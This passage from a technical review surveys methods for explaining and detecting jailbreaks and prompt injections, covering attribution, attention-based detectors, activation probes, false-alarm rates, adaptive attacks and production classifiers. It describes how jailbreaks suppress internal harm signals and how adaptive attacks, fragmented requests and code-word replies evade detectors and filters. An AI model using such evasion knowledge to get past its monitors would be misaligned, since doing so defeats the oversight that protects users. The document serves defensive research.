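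In their main experiment, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three most prominent new features in each of the four successful attacks, and none of the four replies turned into a refusal. This conflicts with their abstract, which says that targeted interventions made the model more robust. They suggest that the effect is spread over many features, but the features they switched off may also have been the wrong ones.

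They tested the error nodes by measuring the KL divergence between the substitute's word probabilities and the model's, with and without those nodes. The divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. The features alone did not reproduce the model's behaviour. The close match with error nodes is not evidence that the features are good, because those nodes supply whatever the features miss.

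### The smallest change that restores a refusal

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces a method called LOCA. It takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers, and looks for the fewest feature changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak too.

Since the two prompts differ in length, LOCA first stretches or shortens the plain request so that each of its tokens has a partner in the jailbreak. It then estimates the effect of patching each feature at each token:

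predicted change = (∇KL · *v*) × ((*h*ᵣ − *h*) · *v*)

KL is the divergence between the first-word probabilities for the plain request and those for the jailbreak. The first factor is how fast KL changes along the feature's direction *v*, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation. A slope of −0.4 and a distance of 3 give a predicted drop in KL of 1.2. LOCA makes the most promising patch, then recalculates everything before choosing the next, because one patch can change the effect of another.

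| Model | Layer at which refusal generally returned | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 and later | 9 |

Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 patches. "Refusal" here means only that the most likely first token of the reply matches that of the reply to the plain request. A check of full replies on 50 Llama prompts also favoured LOCA. But in 10% of the Llama pairs, the replies to the refused request and the successful jailbreak began with the same word, so LOCA had almost nothing to correct.

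In Llama's early layers, the chosen patches were mostly on the user's own words. In the middle layers, they shifted towards punctuation and the template markers after the message, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that these markers matter for refusal. For one AutoDAN prompt, two patches in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template marker, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble a programming task.

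The explanation for the same prompt in layer 3 is much harder to understand. It needed five patches, on features that respond to generic text, website notices and descriptions of chemical companies, among other things. The last patch strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, yet it brought back the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature.

A larger doubt comes from a control experiment in which Kumar and Ahuja paired the words of the jailbreak with random words from the plain request, and LOCA worked about as well as before. They find this counterintuitive and suggest that most words in a refused request carry a similar safety signal by the time LOCA reads them. If so, the patches may be adding a general signal for "refused request" rather than undoing what this particular jailbreak did. Patching in activations from a different refused request would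 help test this. If that worked equally well, the patches would show how to restore refusals but only weakly explain why the original attack succeeded.

Other research is also divided on whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks also helped against quite different classes, which suggests a shared mechanism. LOCA is based on the opposite expectation, that each successful jailbreak needs its own explanation. In *HARC*, three attacks affected the signals for harm and refusal in three different ways, which supports LOCA's expectation, but the random pairing fits a shared mechanism better.

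### Coverage and analyst time

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Anthropic's graphs capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that reading one takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In Zenity Labs' examples, the replacement scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. Zenity Labs expect the substitute to become less accurate as prompts grow longer, and many role-play jailbreaks run to hundreds of words.

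Automation removes only part of this work. LOCA finds its patches in about seven seconds, but Kumar and Ahuja describe interpreting the early-layer results as slow and prone to error. LOCA also needs the plain version of the request, which a service doesn't have when a new jailbreak arrives. An investigator can write one after an incident, when a few hours of analysis may be acceptable. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, analyze the heads once per model, and software can then compute the resulting score for every prompt. That score is similar to a probe's output and no longer explains the individual case.

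## Performance on new data, false alarms and adaptive attackers

A detector may work well on the kind of data its developers used and fail on other data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this for Attention Tracker, which flags a prompt injection when a few chosen attention heads attend too little to the trusted instruction. Neither study covers jailbreak attempts, but both show problems that any detector built on a model's internal values could have.

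### Attention Tracker on an agent's tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on agents, models that call tools, such as a banking service, and act on the results. An attacker who controls part of a tool's output can hide an injection there, and the AgentDojo benchmark simulates such attacks. Kawasaki and Lee treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data, and computed the focus score at the step where the agent reads the injected output.

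Attention Tracker, with heads chosen on the original synthetic examples, had an average AUROC of 0.97 across five models on deepset's single-turn injections. On AgentDojo, the average was 0.57, close to guessing, and individual models ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B.

With Llama 3 8B, harmless inputs have clearly higher focus scores than attacks on deepset, but the scores largely overlap on AgentDojo, where inputs are much longer. Length alone could cause some of this overlap. Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the task and 0.60 to a long bank statement, for a focus score of 0.10/0.70 = 0.14. If an injected line moves 0.02 from the task to the data, the score falls to 0.08/0.70 = 0.11. A slightly longer harmless statement could lower the score to 0.10 without any attack. Kawasaki and Lee think that both the length and the structure of tool outputs matter,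 but their test doesn't separate the two.

### AttnDA and the heads that move the other way

Choosing Attention Tracker's heads using AgentDojo itself raised its average score there only to 0.62, so unsuitable training examples can't fully explain the poor result. Attention Tracker may also do poorly because it drops heads whose attention to the instruction rises under attack. On AgentDojo, about 42% of all heads in Qwen2 1.5B were of this kind.

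AttnDA, the variant by Kawasaki and Lee, can use these heads too. Apart from a small stabilising term, the weight it gives a head is

*w* = (μ(attack) − μ(harmless)) / (σ²(attack) + σ²(harmless))

where μ is the mean of the head's focus scores and σ² is their variance. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total means that an attack is more likely.

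Suppose one head averages 0.60 on harmless inputs and 0.20 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.04 on both. Its weight is −0.40/0.0032 = −125. A second head averages 0.30 on harmless inputs and 0.36 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on both, so its weight is 0.06/0.0008 = 75. A typical harmless input then scores −125 × 0.60 + 75 × 0.30 = −52.5, and a typical attack scores −125 × 0.20 + 75 × 0.36 = 2.

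The next table gives average AUROCs for both methods on four sets of prompt injections. InjecAgent is another collection of tool outputs. LLMail-Inject contains emails from a contest to attack a simulated email assistant (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, matching training data | AttnDA, matching training data |
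|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA scores 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo data, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on one of the other three sets or on the synthetic examples. The attention weights of an agent reading tool outputs therefore contain a usable signal, but training on the other data didn't identify which heads carry it. In Qwen2 1.5B, the head weights learned on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned on the other data, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

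More flexible versions of AttnDA made the problem worse. One version also modelled how the heads within a layer vary together. After training on AgentDojo with Qwen2 1.5B, it scored 0.98 on AgentDojo but 0.26 on InjecAgent, where it ranked most attacks below harmless inputs. The standard version scored 0.88 on AgentDojo and 0.84 on InjecAgent. A developer who tested only on AgentDojo would have picked the version that fails on InjecAgent.

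Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on activations instead of attention. When the training and test data came from different sets, its AUROC averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that activations carry more information about individual words, which makes it easier for a classifier to learn details specific to one dataset. But their classifier read the last layer, and the PIShield paper found that probes on other layers work better for detecting injections. A classifier that read a better layer might narrow the gap.

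The AgentDojo figures are uncertain because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 samples to divide between training and testing. GPU memory limited them to two of the benchmark's task areas. The 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test samples but not from the small training set. About a quarter of the heads had no stable direction when the researchers resampled the training data, so the 42% is a rough estimate. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the study and employs Kawasaki. The results don't obviously favour the company, since the study's own method fails to transfer to AgentDojo.

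### What PIShield and Attention Tracker measure

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared detectors on successful and failed injections. The first section gave some of their results for Attention Tracker and PIShield. They also tested three other methods, which they adapted to the same prompts. The Role Confusion method measures how closely the activations of outside text resemble those of a system message. J-Lens translates activations into words and checks them for concepts related to attacks. The exposure probe, by Dong and colleagues, estimates whether an agent has just read an injection. The table gives the AUROCs.

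| Detector | Qwen3.6-35B, successful | Qwen3.6-35B, failed | Gemma-4-26B, successful | Gemma-4-26B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their probe to recognise data that contain an instruction, whatever the user's task is. A high score therefore means that the model has detected an instruction in the data, not that it will follow it. Attention Tracker measures how much the last token attends to the outside text instead of the user's task, and a model has to attend to an injection to follow it. Gupta and Tembey call the first signal recognition awareness and the second influence awareness.

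The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well. Like PIShield, it was trained to detect the presence of an injection, but it does better on attacks that succeed. Gupta and Tembey point out that it reads the model's state just before the reply begins, but PIShield also reads the last token of the prompt, so the timing can't explain the difference either. The exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo conversations rather than single prompts, and that may matter more than what it was trained to detect.

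The choice of attacks could also have affected the result. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, all made with the same recipe. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), so a detector could score well there partly by detecting the recipe. On Qwen they make up 53 of 800 (7%), yet the gap for Attention Tracker is just as large, so the recipe is unlikely to be the main cause.

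The share of attacks that succeed also determines which detector has the higher overall AUROC. On Qwen, 40% of the attacks succeeded, so Attention Tracker's overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794, almost the same as PIShield's 0.793. If 80% had succeeded, Attention Tracker would have scored 0.897 and PIShield 0.689. A published AUROC for injection detection is therefore hard to interpret without the attack success rate.

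This may also explain part of Attention Tracker's failure on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee labelled inputs by whether they contained an injection, not by whether the model followed it. If the models ignored many injections, their attention may not have shifted much.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

All the results so far in this section are AUROCs, which can be misleading because they don't depend on a threshold. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran Attention Tracker with Qwen2 1.5B on prompt injections hidden in multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC was 1.00, but at the set threshold it missed 69% of the attacks.

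Both figures can be right. Suppose three harmless inputs have focus scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and four attacks have scores of 0.50, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70. Every attack scores below every harmless input, so the ranking is perfect. But if the detector flags scores below 0.60, it catches only one of the four attacks. A threshold of 0.75 would catch them all, but the operator can't know this without labelled examples of that kind of input.

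Prompt Guard, Meta's text classifier, had the opposite problem. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on the Open-Prompt-Injection data but flagged 89% of the harmless inputs. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that studies should report false positive and false negative rates at a threshold chosen in advance.

Zou and colleagues tested how well one threshold works on several kinds of data. The table shows their results for Attention Tracker. The short inputs contained eight styles of prompt injection, and the long inputs contained an instruction to give a wrong answer.

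| Test data | Length | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Short | 0% | 53% |
| Dolly | Short | 0% | 76% |
| MMLU | Short | 0% | 59% |
| BoolQ | Short | 0% | 100% |
| Musique | Long | 99% | 0% |
| NarrativeQA | Long | 98% | 0% |

Attention Tracker flagged nearly every long document, so its zero misses there mean little. Moving the threshold to catch more attacks on short inputs would make it flag even more long documents. When two further sets of attacks were included, it missed 55% of attacks on average. Jia and colleagues had found that it missed no attacks on Open-Prompt-Injection, but they used only one attack style, which combined several tricks.

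PIShield did far better in the same test, flagging 0.5% of harmless inputs and missing 1.4% of attacks on average. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, was much harder for it. Injections were hidden in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, with 100 synthetic documents for each task. The injected text was made to look like a message from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser.

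| Task | Attention Tracker: harmless flagged | Attention Tracker: attacks missed | PIShield: harmless flagged | PIShield: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing papers | 43% | 3% | 0% | 34% |
| Screening CVs | 35% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Summarising emails | 43% | 21% | 0% | 85% |
| Reviewing code | 23% | 19% | 0% | 13% |

PIShield's training data included documents of up to 10,000 words, so length alone may not explain its misses. A message from an organiser can read more like information than an instruction, which would weaken the signal PIShield relies on. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggest that a long text may dilute the signal of an injection, or that the injection's position may matter, but they don't settle the question.

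Thresholds can carry over when the new data resemble the old. The organisers of the email contest set thresholds for four detectors on mostly synthetic data to keep false positives below 5%, then ran the detectors with the same thresholds on 1,000 real Enron emails. According to *LLMail-Inject*, a text classifier flagged none of the emails, two detectors that compare activations before and after the model reads outside data flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and a language model acting as a judge flagged 5.0%.

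A service can do the same with its own harmless traffic, which is plentiful, but this controls only the false positive rate. Estimating how many attacks the detector misses requires realistic attacks, and examples of new ones are scarce.

### When attacks are rare

Even a false positive rate of 5% can be far too high for a large service. Suppose 1,000 out of a million prompts are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 5% raises 900 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

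The table shows the effect of a lower false positive rate if the detector could still catch 90% of attacks.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

A detector with a stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, so the most useful figure is the share of attacks it catches at a very low false positive rate. AUROC gives little information about this range, since a detector can score 0.95 and still catch few attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors for agents, reports the share caught at a false positive rate of 1%. It sets the threshold on the same harmless data it uses for testing, which favours the detectors, because a service has to choose its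 threshold beforehand.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the service responds. Refusing 49,950 harmless prompts would annoy many users, while sending them to a slower, more accurate check takes only extra time and computation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) estimates this extra work for probes that read an agent's activations. At the default threshold, a probe trained on standard data sent a median of 315,000 out of every million tool outputs to the second check. At one second each, those checks would take about 88 hours.

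Much of the excess came from the training data. The probe had learned where in a conversation injections tend to appear and how they tend to look, so it also flagged harmless outputs with the same position or formatting. Training on harmless examples that shared these features cut the number of flagged outputs to 74,000, or about 21 hours of checking. The false alarm rate is still several percent unless a large share of the outputs contain attacks.

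### Harmless prompts that look malicious

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts a study includes. Trivia questions are easy to tell apart from attacks, but a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods is harder because it contains the same words as a harmful request.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set for false alarms in prompt injection detection. It contains harmless sentences with words that are common in injections, such as "ignore". Leading filters at the time had learned to treat such words as signs of an attack. Newer filters make fewer of these errors, but some still flag more harmless prompts as the number of trigger words rises. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter Granite flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other filters had no false positives, regardless of the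 number of trigger words. A filter that never flagged anything would also have no false positives, so these results need to be read together with the share of attacks caught.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calibrated several jailbreak detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. They then kept the thresholds and replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The jailbreak prompts came from GCG. The paper's own detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts at every layer and checks for unusual changes from one layer to the next.

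| Detector | What it reads | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless but suspicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Change in refusals when the prompt shifts slightly | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | Gradients for the model's weights | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HSF | Last-layer activations | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity of activations to a refusal direction | 83% | 5% | 6% |
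| SelfDefend | A language model's judgement of the prompt | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| MTK | Activations at every layer | 95% | 5% | 2% |

The false positive rates of the two gradient methods more than doubled. SelfDefend, which caught the most attacks, also flagged more than half of the suspicious but harmless prompts. HSF shows that access to the model's internal values doesn't guarantee a better result, although HiddenDetect's false positive rate barely changed.

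MTK had an advantage because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts looked suspicious. Zhang and colleagues checked this by adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data. Gradient Cuff's false positive rate on these prompts fell from 12% to 8%, but the share of jailbreaks it caught also fell, from 90% to 85%. SelfDefend's false positive rate fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection. The extra examples helped, but not enough for the other detectors to match MTK.

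GCG prompts may also make detection too easy, because a detector can look for the gibberish string, which no harmless prompt contains. A role-play jailbreak and a harmless story about a crime are much more alike. A better test would pair each jailbreak with a harmless prompt that uses the same framing and some of the same sensitive words.

Few of the attention and attribution studies in the earlier sections include harmless prompts of this kind. The test of AttentionDefense, for example, used simple factual questions, and the detector might flag a crime writer's questions far more often. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, take a stricter approach with SALO, a jailbreak detector that reads activations from several layers and tokens. They calibrate its threshold on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, and keep the same threshold for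 every type of attack.

### Adaptive attackers

A detector that works on existing attacks can still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. In tests by Jia and colleagues, adaptive attacks made Attention Tracker miss most prompt injections.

Detectors that read other internal values can be just as vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them with adaptive jailbreak attempts. GradSafe had caught 71% of ordinary GCG prompts, but on Llama 2 7B it caught 12% of the adaptive ones, and HiddenDetect caught 4%. Neither caught any on Vicuna 7B. HiddenDetect had handled suspicious but harmless prompts well, so a low false positive rate doesn't imply resistance to an informed attacker.

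Two detectors caught most adaptive attacks in tests by their own developers. Zou and colleagues report that PIShield missed at most 2% of adaptive prompt injections, and MTK caught 76% of adaptive jailbreak attempts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Such results apply only to the attack tested, and a better one may exist. Jia and colleagues note that earlier defences for image classifiers often failed soon after publication because their developers had not tested them against strong enough attacks.

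To do harm, a prompt must both evade the detector and get the model to comply. In the test on Llama 2, adaptive jailbreaks aimed at GradSafe succeeded against the model 57% of the time, and GradSafe missed 88% of the adaptive prompts. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 50% of the attacks did both. For MTK, the success rate was 72% and the miss rate 24%, which gives about 17%. These estimates assume that evasion and success are independent. If the changes that hide a prompt from the detector also make it less effective, the true figure is lower.

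These tests assume an attacker who can read the weights of both the model and the detector. This is realistic for an open model with a published detector. An attacker on a closed service has less information but can send many prompts and see which ones the service blocks.

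## Cost and access, compared with the monitors that services run

A live service has to check every prompt, usually before the reply begins. Reading attention weights adds almost no computation, while estimating Shapley values can take hundreds of extra model runs. Each method also needs a certain kind of access to the model and competes with text classifiers and probes that already work at scale.

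### Computation per prompt

A forward pass, in which the model reads a prompt once, is a convenient unit of computation. It takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, an approximation that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on its jailbreak filters, uses. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 trillion operations to read a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The backward pass from an output to the prompt's embeddings takes roughly the same amount again, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass has a corresponding one in the backward pass. Computing gradients for the model's weights, which GradSafe uses, takes more.

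The table gives the computation each method adds to the normal processing of a prompt. The figure for SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt, comes from Kawasaki and Lee.

| Method | Extra work for one prompt | Approximate cost, in readings of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Storing the weights | 0 |
| Gradient lengths, as in Token Highlighter | One backward pass | 1 |
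| SmoothLLM | 10 to 50 forward passes | 10 to 50 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | 100 |
| Shapley values, five orders of 100 words | 500 forward passes on partial prompts | 250 |

Each Shapley run counts as half a reading because the partial prompts contain half the words on average. If one reading takes 0.1 seconds, integrated gradients would delay the reply by about 10 seconds and Shapley values by about 25. A service could run the passes in parallel to shorten the wait, but it would still pay for all of them. Five orders give noisy estimates, and 25 orders would take about 1,250 readings.

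Backward passes also need more memory. A server that only generates text can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs those values again.

A probe takes far less compute than any of these methods except reading attention weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

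### Why fast attention code never stores the full map

Using attention weights takes little computation but can use a lot of memory. Kawasaki and Lee measured this for Attention Tracker and their own variant, AttnDA, which store the same maps. With an input of 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB. A classifier that stored activations rather than attention maps needed 2.2 GB. Running time rose by only a few milliseconds.

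The maps are large because each head has a row and a column for every token. Qwen2 1.5B, one of the models in that study, has 336 heads. At 2 bytes per weight, its maps for 2,048 tokens take 336 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 2.8 GB. Both detectors use only the final token's row from each head, which takes 336 × 2,048 × 2 bytes in total, or about 1.4 MB. The difference grows with prompt length.

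| Tokens in the prompt | Full maps, 336 heads | Final token's row, 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.8 GB | 1.4 MB |
| 10,000 | 67 GB | 6.7 MB |
| 100,000 | 6.7 TB | 67 MB |

Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise of 7.9 GB, well above 2.8 GB, but they don't name the model they used. Temporary copies of the maps, 4-byte numbers or a model with more heads could explain the difference.

Optimised attention code, such as FlashAttention, avoids the problem by working through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeping only running totals. Suppose a token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, and the values of those tokens are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. For a first block of two tokens, the code computes e² + e¹ = 10.11 and 10e² + 20e¹ = 128.3. The second block adds 1 to the first total and 30 to the second. The output is 158.3/11.11 = 14.25, exactly what the code would get by computing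 all three attention weights first. But it has overwritten the scores of each block along the way, so the full set of weights never exists in memory. (Real implementations also rescale the totals to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

Optimised attention code doesn't return the attention weights, so software that reads attention maps has to switch to slower "eager" code, which builds the full matrices. Gupta and Tembey did this for Attention Tracker.

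A service could compute only the final row of each attention map instead of the full map. The model already keeps every earlier token's key in memory while generating a reply, so the software would only have to compare those keys with the final token's query. For 336 heads and keys of length 128, this takes about 176 million operations on a 2,048-token prompt, or 0.003% of the computation for processing the prompt. Kawasaki and Lee suggest such a version but leave it for future work. Better software could therefore solve the memory problem for detectors that use only the last token, but attention rollout would still need the complete matrix from every layer.

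### Hybrid models

Some newer models use full attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, in only some of their layers. The other layers typically update a running summary of the text instead. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models in Gupta and Tembey's experiment, has full attention in 10 of its 40 layers. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also has a hybrid design, according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 and the open frontier*. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists Kimi Delta Attention as one of the model's layer types.

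A hybrid model uses standard attention in only some of its layers, so its attention maps leave out information that moves between tokens in the others. Analysts can compute equivalent weights for some of these other layers, but the weights may be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so they aren't shares of attention. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, but a hybrid model doesn't have one for every layer.

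An attention-based detector can still work on a hybrid model by using its full-attention layers. Attention Tracker found 19 suitable heads in Qwen3.6's 10 full-attention layers, compared with 12 in the 30 attention layers of Gemma-4-26B. It also separated successful prompt injections from harmless inputs better on Qwen3.6 than on Gemma. Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't use attention weights, so they don't need full-attention layers.

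### Access and upkeep

Gupta and Tembey describe white-box access as realistic for an operator running an open model. Customers of a closed model lack this access. They could still estimate Shapley values by sending altered prompts through an API, but 500 runs would mean 500 paid requests to check one message.

Even with access to the weights, reading a very large model's internal values takes engineering work, because a server built for speed may have no ready way to export them. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers had to modify the code of an inference server, the software that runs the model for users, and then collected 3 billion activations overnight.

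Model updates create recurring work, because a monitor that reads activations depends on how one saved version of the model represents information. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts such monitors with text guardrails, which read only prompts and outputs. An update could also change which attention heads respond to an attack, so the operator of an attention-based detector would have to select the heads again or at least check that the old selection still works. A text filter doesn't depend on the model's internal values, although an update can change the replies it has to judge.

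### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers by fine-tuning language models to filter text. One read the prompt and another read the reply. Other language models generated the training data, following a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

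They found that an attacker could evade this design by scattering a request across harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble, or by having the model reply in code words that only make sense next to the prompt. Such disguises can also make the model less capable. On a test of hard science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

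Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes the reply. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so the exchange classifier had to read only about 10% of traffic. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The table compares the four systems. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

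| System | Relative computing cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large. If the earliest system's overhead of 23% also applies to the separate classifiers in the first row, the newest system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

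The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none almost half the time. Even at the first system's rate, one or none would occur about 12% of the time. The bounties and questions also changed between tests. No single jailbreak got past the final system on all eight questions at the required level of detail. Bounty participants found none that did so against the third system either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

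The newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which it scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. This rate includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the share of harmless exchanges the system flagged can't be much higher than 0.05%. The probe doesn't account for most of the drop from the original 0.38%, since the separate classifiers in the table already refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the newest one.

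#### How the probe works

The probe combines activations from every layer at each token into a logit, a number that rises with the estimated chance of harm. During training, it averages the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. If one logit is 8 and the other 15 are −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16 ≈ −1.4, which still indicates harmless text. In live use, the probe smooths the logits with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and needs less memory.

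Training has to deal with the fact that each exchange has only one label, even if it turns harmful late. A standard loss would push the probe to see harm in the harmless opening too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position *t* by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where *z* is the averaged logit. If *z* is −3 in the opening and 4 in the harmful passage, a position in the passage counts e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

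About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded against a version of the probe for Claude Sonnet 4, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of conversations. This nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. Reading the model's internal values therefore seems to add information that another reading of the text doesn't provide. The attackers weren't responding to the probe when they wrote these prompts, so the test provides little evidence about adaptive attacks.

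In the live design, a probe score above a threshold sends the exchange to the classifier, and the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which leans towards harmless. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or about 55,000 of every million exchanges, while about 500 per million were refused. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms that users never notice.

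### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without a jailbreak. The probes read only the prompt, at one middle layer of the model.

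The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked directly for a verdict. The long prompts contain requests placed among whole code repositories and can approach a million tokens.

| Test prompts | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
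| Questions about cybersecurity | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

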